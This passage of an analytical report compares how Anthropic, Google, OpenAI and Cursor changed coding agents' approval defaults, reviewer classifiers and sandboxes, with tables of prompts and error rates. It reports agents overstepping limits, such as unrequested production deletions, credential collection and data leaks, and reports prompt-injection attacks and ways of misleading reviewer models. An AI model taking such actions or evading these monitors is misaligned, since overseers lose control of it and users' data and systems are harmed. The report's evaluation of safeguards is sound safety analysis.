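Anthropic's October 22 update to its August post seems to conflict with these dates. It says auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. But according to the changelog, Enterprise users of Claude Code had already been starting in auto mode for almost a month.

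The update is consistent with the September change if the update and the promised email are about Anthropic's other apps. The September change covered only Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code, while the update refers to "most Claude apps" and its wording implies that the Claude Code default had already changed. Still, the wording is vague enough that an Enterprise administrator could reasonably have thought the Claude Code change was yet to come too.

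Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a later change, made between early November and December 1, that starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. This also suggests that Enterprise organisations in general were no longer on manual mode, since Anthropic probably wouldn't have needed a separate change for this group otherwise.

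The same set of changes also made Claude Code start sessions in auto mode, rather than manual mode as before, when it can't load an organisation's policy and the user hasn't set a mode. Even if the policy turns auto mode off, a session may therefore start in auto mode and stay in it until the policy loads.

### Adjustments since auto mode became the default

Anthropic has continued to expand what the classifier blocks. From version 2.1.257, the classifier stops the agent from collecting the login credentials that cloud machines provide to programs running on them, and from connecting to neighbouring containers that the agent didn't start. From version 2.1.261, it also blocks links to public sharing services if the link contains the shared content, since posting one could leak code or data.

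By late September, auto mode also asked the user the first time the agent tried to use its reading tools on a file outside the workspace. The user can allow such reads from then on or block them in all later sessions. By default, Cursor still allows such reads without asking.

On November 9, however, auto mode and full bypass began turning on agent-written mods without asking the user. Mods, which Claude Code has supported since October, are plugins that can change how the program itself behaves. Claude Code had previously asked the user before turning on a mod that the agent had written.

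A mod can approve some of the agent's actions, and the mod's own tool calls don't prompt the user, even if the user has written an ask rule. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. The folder where the agent saves its mods is also on the protected list, so in auto mode the classifier should review the code before it takes effect. By December 1, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to require approval more often for edits to a session's mods folder, which restored part of the earlier check.

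### The seven actions in Claude Code

The table covers the case where the user has written no rules, the project already declares the package, and the push goes to the project's own repository. With the sandbox on, the count depends on whether the agent can write to the git folder.

| Mode | Applies to | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, February 2025 | Users who had set no mode: until August 14, 2026 on Pro, Max and Team, and until late September elsewhere | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 6 |
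| Accept-edits mode, 2025 | Users who select it | Tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 5 |
| Manual mode with the sandbox on, since October 2025 | Users who let sandboxed commands run without a prompt | Workspace edit, download, push, outside edit; possibly the discard | 4–5 |
| Auto mode, an option since March 2026 | Starting mode on Pro, Max and Team since August 14, and for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on nearly all plans since late September | Usually none; since June, the classifier blocks the discard unless the user asked for it | Usually 0 |
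| Full bypass | Users who select it | None | 0 |

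## Google: Gemini CLI, Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity

Google appears never to have changed the starting mode of Gemini CLI, the terminal agent it released in June 2025. It added looser modes, sandboxes and ways to save approvals, but users who keep the default settings still have to approve six of the seven actions in the example task. Antigravity, the agent-based code editor Google launched in November 2025, started out much looser, because its recommended settings let the agent decide which commands needed approval. In June 2026 Google cut off individual users of Gemini CLI and directed them to Antigravity, so some developers got a different default because they had to switch products.

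### Gemini CLI's approval modes

Google's *Core concepts* defines three modes. In Default, the agent asks before any "potentially impactful action", such as writing a file or running a shell command. In Auto-edit, it changes files without asking but still asks before running commands. In YOLO, it does everything without asking.

Gemini CLI almost certainly asked before making edits and running commands at launch too. According to Google's *Agent mode*, it also powers the VS Code agent in Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant. Google released that agent as a preview on June 25, 2025, and promised "interactive reviews and approvals". In July 2025, after a security report, Google tightened command approval in Gemini CLI 0.1.14.

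Google makes YOLO harder to keep on than the other modes. According to Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*, users can save Auto-edit as their starting mode, but they can start in YOLO only by requesting it on the command line, for example with `--yolo`. In September 2025, users could also switch to either mode during a session with a keyboard shortcut. From version 0.6.0, the shortcut also approved any request already waiting on the screen.

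Users can also turn on a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools under macOS's Seatbelt or in a container. In March and April 2026, Google added support for more kinds of container and built-in sandboxing for Linux and Windows. Cursor and OpenAI had used their sandboxes to justify dropping approval prompts, but Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* mention no such change.

Users can still loosen the rules when answering an approval prompt. Version 0.20.0, released in December 2025, added the option to save an "Always Allow" decision permanently, including for particular shell commands.

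### "Enabled by default" again

On March 17, 2026, Google announced that plan mode was "now enabled by default" in version 0.34.0. New sessions did not open in this read-only mode, which would have made the default approval settings stricter.

But the announcement meant only that plan mode was available. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Google tells people who always want to start in plan mode to change the Default Approval Mode setting. In July, that setting was still `default`, which prompts for approval. Microsoft used the announcement's phrase for Autopilot three months after Google did.

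Version 0.44.0, in May 2026, merged several "Auto modes" into one. "Auto" here probably refers to automatic selection of a Gemini model, since Auto-edit was still a separate approval mode in July.

In the clearest tightening, Gemini CLI has treated folders as untrusted by default since version 0.24.0, released on January 14, 2026. This mainly affects people who have chosen a looser mode. In Code Assist's VS Code agent, for example, YOLO has no effect in an untrusted folder. Version 0.59.0, released in September, made the trust check "fail-closed", meaning Gemini CLI restricts the agent if it can't establish that a folder is trusted.

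Google lists no change to the starting mode up to version 0.60.0, released on September 15. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which continues to 0.62.0, shows no sign of one either. The default has therefore very probably stayed the same up to December 2026, though Google has added more options around it.

### Auto-approve in Gemini Code Assist

The Code Assist agent asks for permission by default, but users can turn on an auto-approve mode. *Unleash Your Development Superpowers* (Chaturvedi and Kapoor, 2026) listed the mode among several "recent feature additions" on March 10, a day after VS Code got its permissions picker.

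The feature was more than seven months old by then. Google's *Gemini Code Assist release notes* first list it on July 31, 2025, as a preview for the code editor IntelliJ, and *What's new in Gemini Code Assist* described it that August. The release notes for March 2026 don't mention it. The March post publicised an existing option, so it shouldn't count as a loosening that month.

Google's *Use the Gemini Code Assist agent mode* explains that VS Code users can turn on full bypass by adding `"geminicodeassist.agentYoloMode": true` to the settings file and reloading the window. The setting stays on, so a developer can make full bypass permanent in Code Assist but not in Gemini CLI, even though both run the same agent. In an untrusted workspace, the agent still asks for approval even with the setting on.

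In IntelliJ, the user ticks a box labelled "Auto-approve changes". Google says the agent then approves all requests, not just the edits that the label suggests. Users can review and roll back the changes once the agent has finished, but rolling back doesn't undo a push.

Auto-approve is easier to turn on in IntelliJ than in VS Code, but only VS Code users can block particular commands, such as `rm -rf`, by removing them from the agent's tools.

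### Antigravity's setup screen

At its launch in November 2025, Antigravity asked new users during setup how much the agent could do on its own. They could choose agent-driven, agent-assisted or review-driven development, or a custom configuration. Altamira, a software company, says the presets combined two policies, one for running terminal commands and one for reviewing the agent's work.

The terminal policy had three levels. Off let only commands on an allowlist run without approval, Auto let the agent decide whether to ask, and Turbo let every command run except those on a denylist. Cursor had abandoned its own denylist four months earlier.

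Mindgard, a security company, reported that agent-assisted development was the default preset in Antigravity. Google recommended it as "a good balance" that let the agent make a decision and come back to the user for approval, but the agent could also decide to proceed without asking. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* also reported that the agent could run commands automatically under default settings.

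In the example task, the preset could produce between zero and about five prompts, depending on the agent's judgement. No separate reviewer model checked that judgement. Codex backs up its agent's judgement with a sandbox for terminal commands, but Antigravity had none at first. When Google added one, it initially worked only on macOS and was off by default, according to DeepakNess's *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*.

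By May 2026, Google had changed the recommended choice on the setup screen to review-driven development and added an option called Secure mode, according to *Google Antigravity*, a guide based on Google's own tutorial. Under review-driven development, the agent asks before it runs terminal commands, so the change tightened approvals for new users who followed the recommendation. People who had already completed setup presumably kept their earlier choice.

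### Looser again in Antigravity 2.0?

In May 2026, Google turned Antigravity into a family of products. The main product became a standalone application for running several agents at once. The original editor continued as Antigravity IDE, and Google added a command-line program, Antigravity CLI.

By summer, the editor offered three security modes: Full access, Sandboxed and Strict. In the forum thread *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user of version 2.1.1 wrote that a fresh installation showed Full access as the default. The user also sometimes set terminal commands to run in the sandbox and found the setting back on "Always Proceed" after reopening the page.

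If the report is right, Google had reversed the spring tightening for new users of the editor within a few months. But the report comes from one person, who was struggling with a malfunctioning sandbox and had reinstalled the program. In its November tutorial, Google tells people installing the editor to "go with defaults for every step", including one called Default Actions, but doesn't give the default values, so the tutorial can't be used to check the report.

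The standalone application no longer seems to ask new users how much freedom to give the agent. In the setup described in Google's tutorial, they sign in, choose a theme and plugins, and accept the terms. Each project inherits a security preset from the general settings, and users can change it for that project. The tutorial doesn't name the initial preset, so the current default is uncertain.

According to Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, an organisation's administrators can require approval for every terminal command, and by default agents cannot access files outside their working folders.

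### The move from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI

On June 18, 2026, Gemini CLI and the Code Assist extensions stopped serving Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and free individual users, while business customers on Code Assist Standard and Enterprise kept access. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs the affected users to Antigravity. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Antigravity CLI, the closest replacement for Gemini CLI, had been available since May.

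In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a user who had been forced to switch complained that Antigravity CLI edited and wrote files without asking, even though its permission setting was called `request-review`, which sounds like Gemini CLI's default. The user also missed the choice of approval modes and wasn't sure whether any of this was intended.

In July, Google released version 1.1.0 of the Antigravity CLI. According to the release notes, *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*, the agent now pauses by default before writing to a file. It shows the changed lines, and the user accepts or rejects them before it saves the file. The release also let users switch between this mode, accept-edits mode and plan mode.

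People who moved from Gemini CLI before version 1.1.0 therefore lost the approval prompt for ordinary edits, although Google hadn't loosened the default in either program. The two changelogs show a tightening in July but not this earlier loss of the prompt.

Google also strengthened the checks on commands in June, when version 1.0.9 of Antigravity CLI began requiring exact matches for PowerShell scripts and complex shell commands and added the git folder to a list of dangerous paths (*github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9*). A user of version 1.1.1 reported that the agent always asked before reading or editing certain places, including the git folder and `.env` files, which often contain passwords (*Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*).

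In September 2026, `request-review` was still the default, and the sandbox was off. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* describes three alternatives. With `proceed-in-sandbox`, commands run without prompts in an isolated environment. With `always-proceed`, the agent never asks for approval. With `strict`, it asks before using any tool that does more than read. Users can also skip all prompts with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which is also the name of the full-bypass flag in Anthropic's Claude Code.

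Antigravity CLI makes the user trust the folder or quit before any of these settings apply. Codex can instead open an untrusted folder in a session with tighter limits.

### How a new product can start looser

A vendor that loosens an existing product's default must either change the program's behavior for people used to being asked for approval or, as Cursor did, treat new and existing users differently. Google didn't face this choice with Antigravity, which had no existing users in November 2025. On the setup screen, Google could also recommend a loose preset and leave the choice to users, though many people accept whatever an installer recommends.

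Antigravity's design also favoured fewer prompts. Google built it for developers who supervise several agents at once, and six prompts from each agent would soon take up most of their time. Instead, the agents produce plans, screenshots, summaries of changes and other "artifacts" for the developer to review. The developer can catch a bad idea in a plan before the agent acts on it, but a summary comes too late to stop a harmful command.

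Antigravity CLI fits this explanation. It was also a new product, but many of its first users came from Gemini CLI and expected to approve edits. Google made edit approval the default within about two months. The complaints may have influenced the decision, though Google could have planned the change before the migration.

Google's work on coding agents now focuses on Antigravity, and the company recently released Antigravity extensions for VS Code, JetBrains editors and Zed. Google was still updating Gemini CLI in autumn 2026, mainly for business customers. Code Assist remains available to businesses, but its release notes from mid-March to mid-June 2026 list little except bug fixes and a new model.

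### The seven actions in Gemini CLI and Antigravity

The table applies to users who have saved no approvals. It gives ranges for Antigravity because the program's handling of edits is uncertain, especially outside the workspace, where it may refuse access instead of asking.

| Product and mode | Applies to | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Default, since June 2025 | Users who have changed no settings | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 6 |
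| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | Users who select it | Tests, download, discard, push; possibly the outside edit | 4–5 |
| Gemini CLI, YOLO | Users who select it | None | 0 |
| Antigravity, agent-assisted, November 2025 | Users who kept the recommended preset | Any commands the agent chose to ask about; possibly the outside edit | 0–5 |
| Antigravity, review-driven, recommended by May 2026 | New users who followed the recommendation | Tests, download, discard, push; possibly one or both edits | 4–6 |
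| Antigravity IDE, Full access, summer 2026 | New installations, according to one user | Probably none | 0 |
| Antigravity CLI before 1.1.0, May–July 2026 | Users who had changed no settings | Tests, download, discard, push; possibly the outside edit | 4–5 |
| Antigravity CLI since 1.1.0, July 2026 | Users who have changed no settings | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push; possibly the outside edit | 5–6 |

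## The reasons vendors gave and the evidence for them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor gave similar reasons for having their agents ask for approval less often. They argued that people approve prompts by reflex, that frequent prompts lead users to turn approvals off entirely, and that waiting for approval is impractical during long tasks. Anthropic published the most evidence. Its data are good evidence that its classifier catches more obviously dangerous commands than a typical person clicking through prompts. The data don't show that the classifier does better than someone who reads every prompt, and in March 2026 Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people.

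### Approval by reflex

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its August figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users weren't really reviewing the commands. Gomes and McPeak made the same argument for Cursor but gave no approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues added that some Codex users lack the expertise to judge a command even when they read it.

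A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless. Reviewer models, which don't get tired, approve requests about as often as people do. OpenAI's approves around 99% of the requests it receives and Cursor's about 96%, even though the sandbox or an allowlist has already handled many routine actions. Someone who carefully read every Claude Code prompt might well approve 97% too.

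Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. The contrast suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show how many commands they would reject if they read those as closely.

Independent research also points to habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, so a general drift towards leniency can't explain the rise. The study covered code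 rather than commands, but commands may get even less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some kind of agent action without close review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that people may click "allow" repeatedly because of fatigue or deadline pressure, and that vendors shouldn't treat those clicks as a wish to hand over the decision. If people do approve by reflex, that is a good reason to change the prompts, but it doesn't show which change they want. Vendors could use fewer or clearer prompts instead of a reviewer model.

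### Prompts and full bypass

Approval prompts can't protect users who have turned them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in full bypass mode, and Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users already had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

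OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues reported that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session without approval prompts or a sandbox.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the claim that prompts themselves drive people to automatic approval. It describes users who turn on YOLO mode to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Of the 290 reports it examined, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that displayed the command but not its effect on the user's files. These counts don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, since they leave out sessions in which it caused no trouble.

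The bypass argument supports offering auto mode more clearly than it supports making it the default. The August change didn't apply to anyone with a saved starting mode, so it didn't automatically switch the least protected users, those who had made full bypass their default, to auto mode.

But many of the users the new default did move had also stopped seeing prompts for most commands, because of their broad allow rules. Auto mode suspends those rules, so the new default was probably safer for these users than their previous settings. Anthropic could also argue that broad rules were spreading so quickly that many people who still answered prompts in August would soon have stopped.

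### Long tasks

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it called asking about every edit and command "a safe default" but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Trębacz and colleagues similarly wrote that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to contact google.com.

Anthropic later reported in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. The article also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning.

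An agent can't work through the night if it has to stop and wait for approval. However, anyone planning an overnight run can select auto mode, as Nuro's engineers did before Anthropic changed the default. The argument is weaker for a developer who is at the keyboard making a small change.

Anthropic also claims that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. When Anthropic published this figure, auto mode wasn't yet the default on any plan, so these users or their employers had chosen it. Developers who rely heavily on agents are probably more likely to choose auto mode, and they probably ship more pull requests regardless of mode. The effect of auto mode itself could therefore be well below 25%, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra pull requests.

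### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

The best evidence for the August change is a controlled study. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

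Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only the person or only the classifier blocked the command. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and about one in ten would still have got through. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

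The results also show that fatigue was only part of the problem. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, showing them fewer prompts would probably not have been enough to make them careful.

Real developers may do better than the testers, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so real developers may instead do worse.

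The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. Anthropic or its contractor planted clearly dangerous commands, whereas many real accidents involve commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't authorise them. The study also counted only the dangerous commands each side caught, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The result therefore means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless actions, which Anthropic had measured separately.

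Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

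Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. If they flagged auto mode sessions less often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears in the published figures.

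The users had also picked their own modes. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have used it mainly for work where little could go wrong. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed limited it to such work. One at the software company Gusto switched out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checked each action by hand. If many people did the same, the manual sessions would contain the riskiest work and would show more harm even if both modes were equally safe.

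### How often Anthropic's classifier is wrong

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March, when auto mode was still an option. The classifier runs a quick filter on each action. Only flagged actions get a slower second check, which can overrule the filter.

| Actions tested | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
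| 52 real actions by overeager agents | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use by reducing needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. It also increases the number of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, because it sometimes clears an action that the filter had rightly flagged.

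Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the actions came from real sessions. The rate represents about nine misses out of 52, a sample so small that the plausible range, by a standard calculation, is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The testers' planted commands were therefore probably an easier test than real work.

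About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic and Vorwerck both present as evidence that the classifier is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Most of Gusto's denials could therefore be false alarms, although one of its engineers said that the blocks they had seen made sense.

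An independent test found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did review, the classifier let through 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

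Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their tasks, which they made ambiguous on purpose. Their result is therefore not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, and Anthropic has tightened auto mode several times since the test in April. But it does show that the classifier was weakest when instructions were vague, which is fairly common in ordinary work.

Apollo Research, an outside company, also tested auto mode for Anthropic in a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Both rates include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so the results on attacks Anthropic never saw are better evidence. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the earlier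 version had caught.

The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot meant to develop a method for testing such reviewers, and gives no rates. It also leaves open what it means for a user to authorise an action, the question behind most of the misses Anthropic had examined in March.

### The comparison with Codex

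Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration. No attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% with full access.

These results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better. In full bypass, with no reviewer, the Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. That left auto mode almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer had many more to prevent and cut them by about 70%. The test mainly shows that these Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

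There are also reasons to be cautious about the zero. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, and an attacker can try scenarios other than the 72 that Trajectory Labs chose. Anthropic notes that the test excluded the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the comparison.

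### OpenAI's 200-fold reduction in stops

Trębacz and colleagues claimed that Auto-review makes Codex stop roughly 200 times less often, and illustrated this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

Of those actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three, a factor of 240, which fits the claim of roughly 200.

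The ratio depends heavily on a very small number of stops. One more would have made it 180, and one fewer would have made it 360. OpenAI warns that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings. The ratio also measures convenience, not safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would never stop for the user.

OpenAI's evidence on safety comes from separate tests, mostly with synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a public test for systems that watch agents, Auto-review caught 96.1% of cases. A case counted as caught if Auto-review rejected any action in the sequence, which is easier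 than catching the one that does the damage.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish a comparison of its automated reviewer, Auto-review, with people. It measured usability on requests that its employees had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often Auto-review rejects requests that a person would approve. It can't show that Auto-review's judgement is better than a person's, because it treats the person's approval as the right answer.

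OpenAI also reported that its testers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving a command, and it doesn't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. It doesn't present Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Cursor's figures

Cursor published less about safety, although it made its reviewer the default for new users before Anthropic did. Gomes and McPeak reported that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that 7% of chats have an interruption. For comparison, they said some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but they didn't explain what had blocked them.

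Cursor's 7% can't be compared with OpenAI's 200-fold reduction, because Cursor counts chats and OpenAI counts stops. One chat may contain hundreds of actions and several interruptions, but Cursor counts it once.

To test the classifier, Cursor reduced about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples. It added synthetic cases of serious harm because such harm is rare in normal work. It also ran cases repeatedly and treated inconsistent answers as a sign that the instructions were unclear. The procedure is sensible, but Gomes and McPeak gave no results from it, so readers can't tell how many dangerous actions the classifier misses or how it compares with a person.

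The figures for Cursor's earlier sandbox also measure interruptions. Cursor described the sandbox in February 2026, and The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) gives the main result, that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic reported a much larger reduction, 84%, for its own sandbox. The two companies may have started from different baselines, since an agent with a long allowlist already asks for approval less often.

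### Who is better off under the new default

In its March post, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise use full bypass, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the added safety is worth. It warned against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for people who had been approving actions manually.

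Anthropic says most of those people weren't reviewing carefully. It tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a low bar, and concluded that it was. The tester study supports that conclusion for the average user but doesn't measure what happens to the minority who do read the prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

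In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026), who had already chosen to switch to auto mode in June, pointed out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about which mode to use.

This can also be an argument for Anthropic's decision. Users who approve everything by reflex are unlikely to look for a safer mode, so the default largely determines how much protection they get. If the default can't suit everyone, it makes sense to choose it for them. Users who read every prompt are more likely to notice the announcement in Claude Code and can return to manual mode with a keyboard shortcut.

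Anthropic didn't report how auto mode compares with other options, such as manual approval inside a sandbox or a sandbox combined with a classifier.

### Willison's case for sandboxes

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, had argued for a sandbox since auto mode first appeared. In March, Willison (2026) was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably limits access to files and the network.

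A sandbox without network access blocks every connection, however good the reason for it sounds, while a classifier that misses 7% of attacks may stop one attempt and allow the next. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but retrying still gives an attacker an advantage against a classifier that it wouldn't give against a fixed limit.

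Anthropic acknowledged this point in its article on containment, writing that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". It objects to sandboxes for practical reasons. In March, it called them "safe but high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and because anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

Some evidence supports this. Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a summary of Cursor's February post, lists internet access as the main thing sandboxed agents still ask for. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox. Cursor reduced the inconvenience by letting sandboxed commands reach common sites, but this weakened the limit that makes a sandbox useful against a hijacked agent.

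However, other vendors have shipped sandboxes by default despite the maintenance they require. Codex and Cursor did so in 2025. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web requests by default. The default rules forbid network access, writing to the git folder and writing outside the project. Zed's makers say they did this because agents can't be trusted to determine what a user would want, and the same doubt applies to a reviewer model.

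A vendor can also use both a sandbox and a reviewer. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays in place. The maintenance argument is therefore a good reason to add a reviewer to a sandbox, but a weaker reason to rely on a reviewer alone. Anthropic's August announcement made the classifier, but not Claude Code's sandbox, the default.

Sandboxes leave uncommitted work exposed, and they fail if the vendor makes a mistake in building them. Anthropic wrote that containment had taken most of its engineering effort in this area and had produced many of its most surprising security failures. In May, Willison (2026) complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but praised Anthropic for documenting its own thoroughly.

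Willison (2026) had a mixed response to the August change. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the classifier had still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He planned to look for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which suggests that he didn't think existing sandboxes were convenient enough either.

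Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that an attacker might target. Rehberger's result is consistent with the zero successes in 720 attempts because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks that it had developed against an older model, while Rehberger looked for a weakness in auto mode itself.

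## Did competitors' releases drive the changes?

Competition probably affected when vendors loosened their approval rules and how they presented the changes. But the release dates don't show that any vendor changed its default because a rival had. Among these vendors, OpenAI was the first to let an agent run commands freely in a sandbox by default, Anthropic was the first to release a reviewer model, and Cursor was the first to make one its starting mode. OpenAI and Microsoft still leave approval decisions to the user by default.

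### The combined timeline

The table lists the main changes from all the product histories.

| Date | Product | New option | Changed starting mode or default | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2024 | Copilot | Preview of multi-file edits that apply at once | | |
| December 17, 2024 | Cursor 0.44 | YOLO mode | Edits saved before review, if not earlier | |
| April 2025 | Codex | Full Auto, sandboxed on macOS | | |
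| July 9, 2025 | VS Code 1.102 | Allowlist for terminal commands | | |
| July 31, 2025 | Gemini Code Assist | Auto-approve preview | | |
| About August 7, 2025 | Codex 0.15.0 | | Free action inside a sandbox in trusted folders | |
| September 11, 2025 | VS Code 1.104 | | | Approval for edits to sensitive files and outside the workspace |
| October 2025 | Claude Code | Sandbox | | |
| Late October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | | Commands run in a sandbox on Macs | |
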